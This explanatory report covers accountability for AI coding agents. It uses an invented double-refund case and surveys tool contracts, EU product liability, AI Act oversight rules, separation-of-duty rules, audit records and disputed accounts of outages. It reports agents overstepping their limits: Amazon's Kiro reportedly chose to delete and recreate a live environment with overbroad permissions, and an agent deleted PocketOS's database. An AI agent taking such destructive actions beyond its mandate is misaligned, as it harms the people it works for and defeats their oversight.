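The LLVM project, which develops tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January that requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review AI output before they ask anyone else to, and they are fully accountable for it as its authors. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval.

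All three projects hold the submitter responsible first, and the four-part test suggests why this can be fair. A volunteer decides what to submit, can take as long as she likes to understand it, and usually loses little by not submitting it. An employee whose manager counts pull requests doesn't have the same freedom. Some kernel contributors are employees too, so whether they pass the test depends partly on their employers. A company that adopts the kernel's rule therefore also has to let its engineers hold back changes they can't explain.

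### Who answers for the double refunds

The invented team's refund change involved at least five decisions. Suppose the owner of the payment code had treated it as an ordinary change, and the colleague who approved it had the planned half hour.

| Decision | Accountable person | What they have to explain | Do they pass the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: give the work to an agent | The engineer who wrote the request | Why he wrote only one sentence | Yes. He knew that no customer should get a refund twice, and had time to add it |
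| Risk tier: treat the change as ordinary | The owner of the payment code | Why code that moves money got an ordinary review | Yes. She knew what the code did and could choose a stricter tier |
| Merge | The colleague who approved it | What she checked | Yes, if she could also look up the bank's rules or ask the owner |
| Release: send it to all customers at once | The engineer who runs the live system | Why merged payment code goes live without a gradual release | Yes. He chose this setting and could change it |
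| Pace: aim for 100 changes a week | The head of engineering | Why she planned for 100 changes with time to review 60 | Yes, unless lowering the target would cost her the job |

All five can fairly be asked to answer for their decisions, but they don't necessarily all deserve blame. The colleague may have the best defence, because if careful reviews catch 45% of serious defects, as in the team's test with planted defects, a careful reviewer would probably have missed this one too. The engineer who wrote the request and the owner of the payment code have decisions that are harder to defend, because adding one more sentence or setting a stricter tier would have taken very little effort.

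The head of engineering can't be the only one who asks the questions, because she would be judging a reviewer whose workload she had set. She should account for the pace to someone else, such as the chief executive.

Now suppose the colleague had eight reviews to finish in the last 40 minutes of the day, which left five minutes for the refund change. If she could have postponed the change until morning without trouble, she had more than five minutes, so she still passes the test and has to explain why she didn't wait.

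But if the head of engineering told everyone to clear the queue by evening and counted merges in pay reviews, the colleague didn't have enough time to review the code properly and risked a worse pay review if she delayed the merge. She can say what she looked at, but it isn't fair to hold her responsible for the merge. The head of engineering has to explain why payment code went live after a review too short to be meaningful.

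It would still be wrong to say that her deadline caused the double refunds. Suppose that, of every 100 serious defects, a five-minute review catches 10 and a half-hour review catches those 10 plus another 35. The longer review would then catch only 35 of the 90 defects that the short one misses, or about 39%, so this fault would probably have got through anyway.

The effect of the pace is clearer over a year. With ten payment changes a week and a serious defect in 2% of them, the team creates about ten serious defects a year. If every review takes five minutes instead of half an hour, three or four more of those defects reach customers. The head of engineering can fairly answer for the additional ones, even though nobody can identify them.

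For its riskiest tasks, the team can fill in a table like this before an agent starts. Anyone who can't accept their row can say so while there is still time to add a reviewer or reduce the number of changes. If nobody passes the test for a row, the agent shouldn't start.

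## Checking what contracts and law assign

The five people who have to explain the refund change don't necessarily have to pay for it. Contracts and law determine who pays, and that can be a company that wasn't to blame or whoever suffered the loss. A team should find out who would pay before anything goes wrong, while it can still negotiate terms, buy insurance or choose another tool.

### What the tool makers' contracts assign

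*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. The makers usually give customers whatever rights they have in the generated code, and make customers responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. This responsibility doesn't depend on how independently the agent works, so an engineer who leaves an agent alone for six hours is as responsible for the result as one who accepts a single suggested line.

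A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells, and a disclaimer withdraws that promise. Anthropic's consumer terms provide Claude "as is", and customers use it at their own risk. A customer whose agent writes faulty code therefore can't easily argue that Anthropic promised working code.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Replit's customers promise to cover any loss that their use of its platform causes Replit. If a shop sued Replit over code that the invented team had written there, the team's company might have to pay Replit's costs. Indemnities can also protect the customer, and OpenAI offers its business customers some cover for claims about its models' output, unless they switched off or ignored relevant safety features. Such promises typically cover claims that the output copies somebody else's work, so they wouldn't help a company whose code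 paid refunds twice.

A liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. If the invented company had paid $1,200 under such terms and lost $20,000, it could recover at most 6% of its loss, and only if the disclaimer did not bar its claim.

These terms were current on 12 February 2026, but makers revise them. Companies often buy the same tools under business contracts, which can have different caps. The evidence is also stronger for some of the nine tools than for others. The only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a service level agreement from 2023, and Treude quotes nothing from it. A team should look for the disclaimer, the indemnities and the cap in the contract it accepted.

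The makers have good reasons for these clauses. They don't know what their customers' code is for, and the same function might run on a hobby website or move millions of dollars. Suppose a maker charges $100 a month, and one customer in 10,000 loses $5 million a year through a fault in the agent's code. Covering those losses would cost the maker $500 per customer per year, or 42% of its revenue. It would probably charge everyone more, including customers who risk nothing. Customers can also prevent many of these losses more easily than the maker can, by testing the code or limiting what it can do.

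The main objection is that customers can't always do the checking the contracts require. Treude points out that validating the output gets harder as agents do more by themselves. Customers also can't inspect the model, and they see only their own failures, while the maker may see the same failure at hundreds of companies. The tools rarely remind developers of these duties, so a developer may see them only once, when creating an account.

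The objection is stronger for an agent's actions than for its code. The invented team had an afternoon to read the refund change before merging it, but Crane had no chance to check the deletion of PocketOS's database before it happened. Anthropic's terms already cover both, since they define "actions" to include operating other software. A fairer contract might leave the customer responsible for code it chose to merge, and have the maker share the loss when an agent does something nobody asked for or could have stopped. None of the terms Treude quotes makes this distinction.

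A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The shops never accepted the tool maker's terms, and neither did anyone the software might injure.

### When software injures someone in the EU

EU law has long allowed people to claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Anyone who develops software, including a provider of AI systems, counts as its manufacturer.

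In a second invented case, a company sells software that controls insulin pumps. An agent rewrites the code that resends a command when no confirmation arrives. The pump delivers a dose, the confirmation gets lost, and the patient receives the same dose again. This is the same fault as in the refund case, but the legal position is very different.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Pump software that can repeat a dose is almost certainly defective. An app that crashes without endangering anyone is not, because the test is about safety rather than how well the product works. A warning in the manual isn't enough to make a dangerous product safe. The company also couldn't defend itself by arguing that an update introduced the fault long after the sale, because it controlled the update.

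The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard for somebody who has never seen the code, so the directive helps in several steps:

- If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile documents that didn't exist before.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
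- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the patient would have to explain how an AI system works inside, they only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence wouldn't help here, since one test with a lost confirmation would have revealed the fault. The company's ignorance is no defence, and neither is the fact that an agent wrote the code. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

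Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial loss isn't enough. The shops in the refund case lost only money, so they can't use this law, even if some of them belong to sole traders. PocketOS couldn't have used it either, since it is a company and its database was for business.

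If an agent deleted someone's family photos, that person might have a claim if a court found the agent defective and there was no free way to restore the files. Summaries of the law can mislead people who use the same files at home and at work. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the directive covers data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", but the official text excludes any data used for work, even if the owner also uses them privately.

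Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract's disclaimer or $100 liability cap against the injured person. Businesses can still divide the cost among themselves, and a company that has paid the injured person can try to recover money from other liable parties. A small software company and a larger manufacturer can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't ask the software company to contribute.

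It is much less clear whether the agent's maker would be liable to the patient. The agent is a product, but it isn't part of the pump. The code it wrote is part of the pump, but the directive treats source code by itself as information rather than a product, and the pump company is the more obvious developer of the finished program. The patient's lawyer could argue that the agent's maker supplied a defective component. The pump company is liable either way, so the patient may not need an answer, but the company might want one when it looks for someone to share the cost of compensation. No court has decided the question under the new directive.

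### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original rule, that the directive covers products placed on the market after that date. A later correction, which Baird (2026) notes in a law blog, changed the date to 8 December, so the directive also covers products placed on the market on 9 December.

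According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law with less than four months left before the deadline, and another twelve countries had draft laws. In November, Eversheds Sutherland still listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania, because it names the act and the date parliament adopted it.

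Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Its courts will also be able to order companies that nobody has sued, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. In a German case about the insulin pump, the court might therefore ask the agent's maker for evidence, though the maker could refuse to reveal trade secrets. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by early December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so they have to use the older national law in the meantime.

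Countries have little freedom to change the rules, but some differences remain. Finland won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also plan to help claimants even when their difficulties of proof are not "excessive". Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

The date is hard to apply to software that changes every day. The old rules still apply to a product first sold before 9 December 2026, but an update can turn it into a new product if it is a substantial modification. Unless more specific safety rules apply, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The number of changed lines doesn't matter. An agent could rewrite half of the pump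 software without making a substantial modification, or make one with a short change that lets the pump choose doses by itself.

The United Kingdom is considering something similar. In October 2026 its Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that a final report should follow in late 2027. The law will stay the same until the government acts on that report.

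### Human oversight and the excuse that the AI acted alone

Product liability deals with harm after it has happened. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties in advance, which increase with the risk a system poses (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Claims about AI that fall outside product liability therefore still depend mostly on each country's contract and negligence law.

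Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement comes close to the first two parts of the four-part test. "Support" might include enough time, but the article doesn't explicitly mention time or protection for someone who says no.

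The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. It lists uses such as hiring, access to education and assessing whether someone can get a loan, and it also covers AI systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Writing software isn't on the list, so a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code. But if the agent builds an AI system that scores loan applicants, that system is normally high-risk, and the bank that uses it must arrange human oversight of the scoring. This duty applies to the finished system's decisions about people and doesn't require a human to review every pull request.

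The refund code is neither an AI system nor on the list, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to it. But they might apply to the head of engineering if she bought an AI system that evaluates her engineers from their pull requests, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

These duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank that commissions a loan-scoring system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin.

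A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a shop sued the invented company there, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had changed the reference numbers on its own.

AB 316 doesn't make the company liable, however. The shop would still have to prove its case, and the company could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law removes one excuse but doesn't specify how much testing or review is enough. It also applies to anyone who developed the AI, so the tool maker can't use the excuse either.

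Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is guidance rather than a binding rule. It recommends limiting what agents can reach, deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, and dividing responsibilities clearly among the people and companies involved. It also warns that people can start approving actions out of habit. A company that skips the recommended precautions may still find it harder to argue, after a failure, that it took reasonable care.

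### Rules that separate writing from approving

Some companies must already have each change approved by someone other than the person who wrote it. These rules predate coding agents and are meant to stop one dishonest or careless employee from changing an important system alone.

Businesses that handle payment card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, usually because their contracts with banks or card companies require it. The standard requires them to review custom software for security weaknesses before release. If people do the review by hand, the reviewer must not be the code's author and must know how to review code and write it securely, and management must approve the change before release. The standard also requires authorised people to approve changes to live systems.

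The invented team's service probably falls under this standard if it handles card numbers. An AI reviewer may help the team meet the requirement to look for weaknesses, since the standard allows automated review. But the AI reviewer can't reasonably count as "management" or an authorised person. A team that wants an AI system to give the only approval should first get its assessor's written agreement.

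Agents also make it less clear who the author is. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer who gave it the task could approve the result and claim that a second party had checked it. One person would then have requested, accepted and released a change to payment code, which the rule is meant to prevent. Teams should therefore treat the person who instructed the agent as the author, as GitHub does with Copilot's pull requests. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, that person was often the only one who examined the change, but relying on that review alone could be a breach in a payments company.

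Companies listed on American stock exchanges face a less specific rule. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. The Act doesn't mention pull requests, but if an engineer could quietly change the program that calculates revenue, the published figures might be wrong. Auditors therefore commonly check that nobody can write and release such a change alone.

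An AI reviewer could be part of this control. An auditor would want to know who can edit its instructions, whether anyone has tested how much it misses, and what happens when the model behind it changes. If the engineer who writes the code can also tell the reviewer what to ignore, the two aren't meaningfully separate. Even with better safeguards, an AI system's approval may not be accepted in place of a person's. Neither set of rules is clear on this, so in practice it depends on the assessor or auditor.

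Following these rules doesn't guarantee that a change is correct. In the invented refund example, the engineer who wrote the request was the change's human author in this sense, and a colleague approved it. With management's approval, the change could also have met the payment-card rule, and the bank would still have paid some refunds twice.

### Who might owe what for the double refunds

Suppose the double refunds cost the shops $20,000. The product liability directive doesn't help them because they lost only money. They would rely mainly on their contracts with the payments company. The table shows the likely legal position in many countries, though details differ.

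| Between | Likely position | What is unsettled or depends on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The company and the shops | The company owes the shops the money it paid out without their permission | Whether the company's own terms limit this, and whether payment regulations override them |
| The shops and their customers | Customers generally have to return the second refund | Whether a customer who honestly spent the money has to repay all of it |
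| The company and the tool maker | The company bears the loss, because of the disclaimer | Whether courts will apply such terms differently when an agent acts with little human control |
| The company and its engineers | The company bears the loss, because employers usually pay for their employees' ordinary mistakes | Whether an engineer was so reckless that the company could recover something from them |

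If customers return $5,000, the company is left with $15,000 to pay. The tool maker's liability is capped at $1,200, so the company could recover at most 8% of that from the maker, and probably nothing, since the maker never promised correct code. The company might recover more from an insurer if its policy doesn't exclude faults in AI-written code.

The engineers, including the colleague who approved the change, probably do not owe the shops anything personally. Many countries legally limit an employer's ability to make engineers pay for faults they approved. Making them pay would also give them a strong reason to refuse every review, or to hide mistakes that the shops need to know about.

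The company's position could get worse if it promised the shops more in their contract than its pipeline delivers. Suppose it told them that a qualified engineer carefully reviews every change to payment code, but its reviewers had only five minutes per change. The shops could then complain about a broken promise as well as a faulty refund, and a cap that covers honest mistakes might not protect a company that had misled them. Before the team lets agents merge or release code with less human review, somebody should read the promises it has made to customers, card companies and insurers, which may require a person to approve even changes in the team's lowest risk tier.

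## Keeping records and investigating a failure

If the invented company promised its shops that an engineer reviews every change to payment code, a shop that lost money can ask whether anybody reviewed this one. The pull request shows that a colleague approved it on the afternoon it went live, but not whether she looked at how the code creates reference numbers or what she thought the bank would do with a repeated refund.

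Whoever investigates the double refunds will want to know what the engineer asked for, what the agent did, who had to check the result, what they checked and who released it. The team's existing systems record only some of this, and they delete part of what they record within days.

### What coding platforms record

Farrag and Saber divided the process from request to live system into nine steps and asked five questions about each: who may act, who acted, who must check the result, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. They searched 121 archived documents, of which 107 were distinct, for answers. The documents included product documentation for the four coding tools and 18 policy documents from seven companies. The current version of their preprint dates from September 2026.

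The terms that make users responsible for checking the output don't mention steps such as review or merging, which the platforms record in detail. But Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that records whether anyone did the checking the terms require. An approval shows that someone authorized to approve did so, but it doesn't show what they understood.

GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review. According to GitHub's documentation, the entry has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what they assessed. The log keeps most events for 180 days, but it keeps events such as sending code to the repository for only seven. A reviewer who reads every line and then merges the change without submitting a review leaves no record of having read it.

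Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from this record who had endorsed the change. This seems too strong, because a pull request normally shows who approved it for as long as the repository exists. For example, He and colleagues could count silent approvals in company records going back to January 2024. But an administrator can delete a repository along with its pull requests, so a team that may need to prove an approval later should also keep a copy of the approval elsewhere.

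### When a product gives the approval

Cursor's terms make the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". But Cursor's product for approving low-risk pull requests can evaluate a change in the user's place, and the platform stores the result as an approval. The product withholds approval only if the change exceeds the customer's risk limit or fails the customer's other criteria, or if an AI reviewer has flagged something that needs a person's attention.

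Farrag and Saber object that nobody can tell from the approval whether a person or the product judged the change. They don't claim a legal contradiction, since a customer can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. GitHub's log has a field that marks an AI agent as the actor. But Cursor's automations run under the account of the user who set them up, unless the team moves them to a shared account, and the documentation doesn't say that GitHub would mark either account as an agent.

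Suppose the invented team had used this product and the refund change had scored as low-risk. An investigator might find an approval under the name of an engineer who set the risk limit in the spring and never saw the change. Questioning her about the code would be unfair, but she could explain the limit. The team should therefore record the risk score, the limit, who set it, and when.

GitHub's cloud agent leaves a clearer trail and can't approve or merge its own pull requests. Its commits are signed, name the agent as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, and link to a log of its session. An investigator can see who did what, but still not whether the approver read the code. The contrast with Cursor narrowed on 1 September 2026, when GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot's code review, a separate feature, approve pull requests. This option is off by default.

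Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than teams, and they found no case in which a missing record had prevented an investigation. It is also hard to prove that documentation omits a subject. They first made eight such claims, and other readers refuted five. They advise considering that rate when judging their main finding, although a second reader rechecked the tools' documentation and found no record of the required checking.

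Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from real repositories. Reviewers were explicitly involved in 15.4% of the merged ones, and 33.1% of the rejected ones had no visible reason for rejection. Someone may still have carefully read the pull requests that show no reviewer involvement, since reading leaves no trace.

### What signatures and build provenance prove

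A signed commit carries a mark made with a secret key. Anyone can check the mark with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the commit has changed. A successful check proves that a person or program with access to the key signed exactly this code, but the key's owner may not have written or understood it, because an agent on an engineer's computer may be able to sign with her key. Cursor's cloud agents have their own key, which confirms that a commit came from Cursor but not whether a person or an agent wrote it.

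Provenance tools record how code becomes a finished program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a team can prove which code and which build process produced a program. The lowest level only requires a record to exist, while at higher levels the build service signs the record and makes it hard to forge. With in-toto, a team defines which steps must happen before a release and who may carry out each one. Each step produces a signed record, and a program checks that no record is missing.

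In the invented case, an investigator could use these tools to prove that the build service made the live program from the agent's commit, and that the tests ran on the same commit. The investigator could then rule out that somebody had swapped the code.

However, this proof doesn't show that the tests were useful. The stand-in bank always replied, and signing the test results doesn't change that. As Farrag and Saber note, these tools establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. The team could require a signature for review too, but a reviewer can sign without reading the change just as easily as she can click "Approve".

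### A record for the refund change

The pipeline can collect most of what an investigator needs, and people only have to add what only they know. The table shows what the record might have contained for the hypothetical refund change.

| What to record | Entry for the refund change | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Retry failed refunds automatically, so that customers stop calling support." | The pipeline copies it from the task |
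| Agent and model | Exact versions, with a link to the log of commands | The pipeline |
| Risk tier | Ordinary, set by the owner of the payment code | The owner |
| Automatic checks | All tests passed. The stand-in bank always replies | The pipeline gives the results, the author adds what they don't cover |
| What the reviewer examined | The retry loop and its tests, but not the bank's rules on reference numbers | The reviewer |
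| What the reviewer concluded | Safe to merge, assuming the bank recognises a repeated refund | The reviewer |
| Release | To all customers that evening, under a standing setting | The pipeline, with the name of the engineer who chose the setting |

The most useful entries here are those that record what nobody checked. They would lead an investigator to the reference numbers within minutes, and they might have prevented the fault if writing down the assumption about the bank had made the reviewer look it up. But a reviewer who doesn't know that reference numbers matter won't list them as unchecked.

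Recording the model version helps the team find related faults. If one version mishandled the reference numbers, the team can search for everything else it changed in the payment code. The log of commands shows what the agent did. Repeating the original instruction is less informative, since an agent may write different code the second time.

### Cost, privacy and empty records

Suppose people need three minutes per change to write their entries. Doing this for all 100 of the invented team's weekly changes would take five hours, but the team had only 3.5 hours to spare after sorting its changes into risk tiers. Doing it for just the ten changes that can move money would take half an hour. The team should ask for written entries only on those ten and let the pipeline record the rest automatically.

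An agent's logs can contain customer data, or passwords from files the agent opened. The team should remove secrets before storing a log, and restrict who can read it. The team could keep the short decision record for several years and delete the full log sooner. Deleting the log after six months would protect customers better, but it would leave less evidence about a fault that takes a year to appear.

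The records also show how individual engineers work, so a manager could use them to find out who reviews slowly or admits to gaps. Engineers who expect this will write only what sounds safe. They may also worry that "I didn't check the bank's rules" will look bad in court, and it might. The company has to decide whether to accept that legal risk or not know what its reviewers skipped.

The record can become another formality. Farrag and Saber mention the objection that reading code leaves no natural trace, and that a compulsory record shows compliance rather than judgement. This objection has considerable merit, because a reviewer who approves by reflex can paste the same sentence into every record.

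The team can test for this by picking five records a month and asking the reviewers to explain them. If most of that month's 40 or so payment records have the same wording, the team should find out why. It shouldn't ask for entries that nobody will read.

### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Outsiders may not be able to tell what part an AI system played in a failure, even when the company involved has good records. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about two sets of incidents.

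In December 2025, a 13-hour outage hit a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to see their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let AWS's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's original report in February relied on anonymous employees. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, that report said Kiro normally needs two people's sign-off but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

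Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It then introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that an agent had deleted the environment.

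Both accounts may be true. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and a badly configured role may have allowed it to. Amazon is right that any tool could have misused that role, but this doesn't show that another tool, or an engineer, would have chosen to delete anything. The agent's choice also doesn't explain why one operator's permissions were enough to delete the environment.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to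 The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one omitted the reference to AI.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and a spokesperson specifically denied the sign-off rule to Fortune (2026).

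Part of the disagreement may come from wording. An engineer who changes a setting by hand because an agent gave bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, but the change contains no AI-written code. Wording may also explain the disagreement over approval rules. NDTV cites a Business Insider report that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which requires engineers to get two reviews before deployment. If that rule applies to everyone, Amazon could truthfully say that it has no new requirement specifically for people who use AI. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the reference to AI disappeared from the document.

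Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect the product's reputation. Employees who spoke anonymously may have had their own reasons, and readers can't question them. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. If so, calling the cause either "AI" or "user error" would leave out the possible role of the job cuts.

Amazon doesn't seem to have published a fuller account of either set of incidents since March. An AWS speaker at its re:Invent conference in late 2026 said developers remain responsible for what their agents build, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026). That statement makes clear who will be accountable for future failures, but it doesn't explain the earlier incidents.

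The invented team can avoid some of this confusion by recording, for each change, whether an agent wrote the code, gave advice, or acted on a live system by itself. A label that covers only authorship would not have shown AI's role in Amazon's wiki incident.

### Blaming AI by default

On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email for about a day. Microsoft, which promotes AI agents heavily, stated the next day that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). Microsoft traced the problem to an earlier network capacity upgrade.

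Two days later, Microsoft's preliminary report gave a more detailed and somewhat different explanation, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) summarises. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on the servers that connect customers to their email. The fix worked for more than three months, but it contained a fault that made newer, more powerful servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful machines.

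About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same servers. An unrelated fault had already disabled nearly 14% of their capacity. If the remaining servers shared the work evenly, each had about 16% more to do (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). When American offices reached their busiest hours, servers began to freeze. A safety system moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that a Microsoft executive likewise attributed the outage to three main factors.

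IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* quotes a technology executive who recommends strong monitoring and the ability to roll back quickly. Both are sensible for code written by people too, but Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help because the faulty change was months old. Investigators would miss a fault like this if they looked only at the past week's changes, or if their log kept events for only seven days.

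Microsoft sells AI agents and made its denial before it had finished investigating, so the denial alone is weak evidence. The preliminary report is stronger evidence because it explains the failure without involving an AI agent. Microsoft hasn't said whether anybody used AI to write the July fix, but the answer wouldn't change the main repairs, such as testing on the servers that customers use.

Agents will also turn up in more investigations because they write more of the code. If they write 90% of a company's changes and make mistakes at the same rate as people, they will have written about 90% of the faulty changes. To show that agents are the problem, the company would have to compare their failure rate with people's on similar work, or find a particular mistake that agents make and people rarely do.

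### Investigating the double refunds

The invented team first stops the harm by restoring the old refund code and asking the bank to block duplicate payments that haven't gone out yet. It also copies any logs that the platform is about to delete.

Agents can help investigate a failure. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm on Amazon's Kiro team at 2:33 one Sunday morning. An agent had a diagnosis ready less than 14 minutes later, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which keeps the risk low. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The agent also had an alarm to start from, whereas the refund fault never set one off, so somebody would first have had to notice it.

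Next, the team writes a timeline from system records, because people's memories of a busy week are unreliable. Suppose the faulty code was live for 168 hours before anyone noticed and two more while the team fixed it. If double refunds happened at a steady rate, halving the repair time would have prevented less than 1% of them. A daily comparison of the bank's payments with the shops' requests would have revealed the fault within 24 hours and prevented about 85%. Without the timeline, the team might have spent its effort on faster repairs.

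The team then separates the trigger from the conditions that let it cause harm. The trigger was a lost reply from the bank, which the team can't prevent. The conditions include the new reference numbers, the one-sentence request, the stand-in bank that always replied, the ordinary risk tier, the release to all customers at once, and the absence of a limit at the bank. The team asks what would have happened if each condition had been different. Keeping the old reference numbers would have prevented all the second refunds, but a longer review might not have. Several changes could each have prevented the loss, so it makes little sense to search for a single root cause.

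The team can then use the decision record and the four-part test for fair accountability to ask who could have stopped the fault. The investigator should focus on what each person knew at the time, because the mistake looks obvious once everybody knows about the reference numbers, and it is easy to forget that it was one detail in one of a hundred changes that week.

Finally, every repair gets an owner, a deadline and a test.

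| Repair | Owner | Deadline | How the team will know it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the stand-in bank lose some replies | Owner of the payment code | One week | The faulty version now fails the tests |
| Compare payments with refund requests daily | Engineer who runs the live system | Two weeks | A duplicate planted in test data raises an alarm |
| Put all code that moves money in the strictest tier | Owner of the payment code | Today | Next month's sample finds none in a lower tier |
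| Accept fewer changes or add review hours | Head of engineering | One month | Payment reviews take as long as the team planned |

"Be more careful with reviews" isn't in the table because nobody can test whether it has happened. Written guidance is also a weak repair. Amazon says it addressed the problem behind its wiki incident and updated its internal guidance, but guidance goes out of date, as the wiki had. A limit on how far one engineer's mistake can spread works even if nobody reads the guidance.

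### Blameless reviews and accountability

Many software companies hold blameless reviews after a failure. People describe what they did and why it seemed reasonable, and managers agree not to punish honest mistakes. This seems to conflict with Bovens's view that accountability requires the possibility of consequences.

Much of the conflict disappears because consequences don't have to be punishments. An engineer faces consequences when she has to explain her approval to colleagues, hear what they think of it and spend a week on the repair, even if her pay and job are never at risk.

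Some conflict remains over how the company may use what people say in the investigation. Suppose the colleague on the invented team approved the refund change in five minutes because the head of engineering wanted the queue empty by evening. If the colleague expects to lose a bonus for admitting this, she may claim that she read the code carefully. The team would then conclude that a careful review had missed the fault, and would not change its pace. People are more likely to answer honestly if the company promises not to punish them for what they say, but the company may then have to leave some carelessness unpunished.

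The company should therefore say what the promise does not cover before anything goes wrong. It could exclude deliberately concealing something and repeatedly ignoring a known rule, and investigate those cases separately, using evidence from outside the review.

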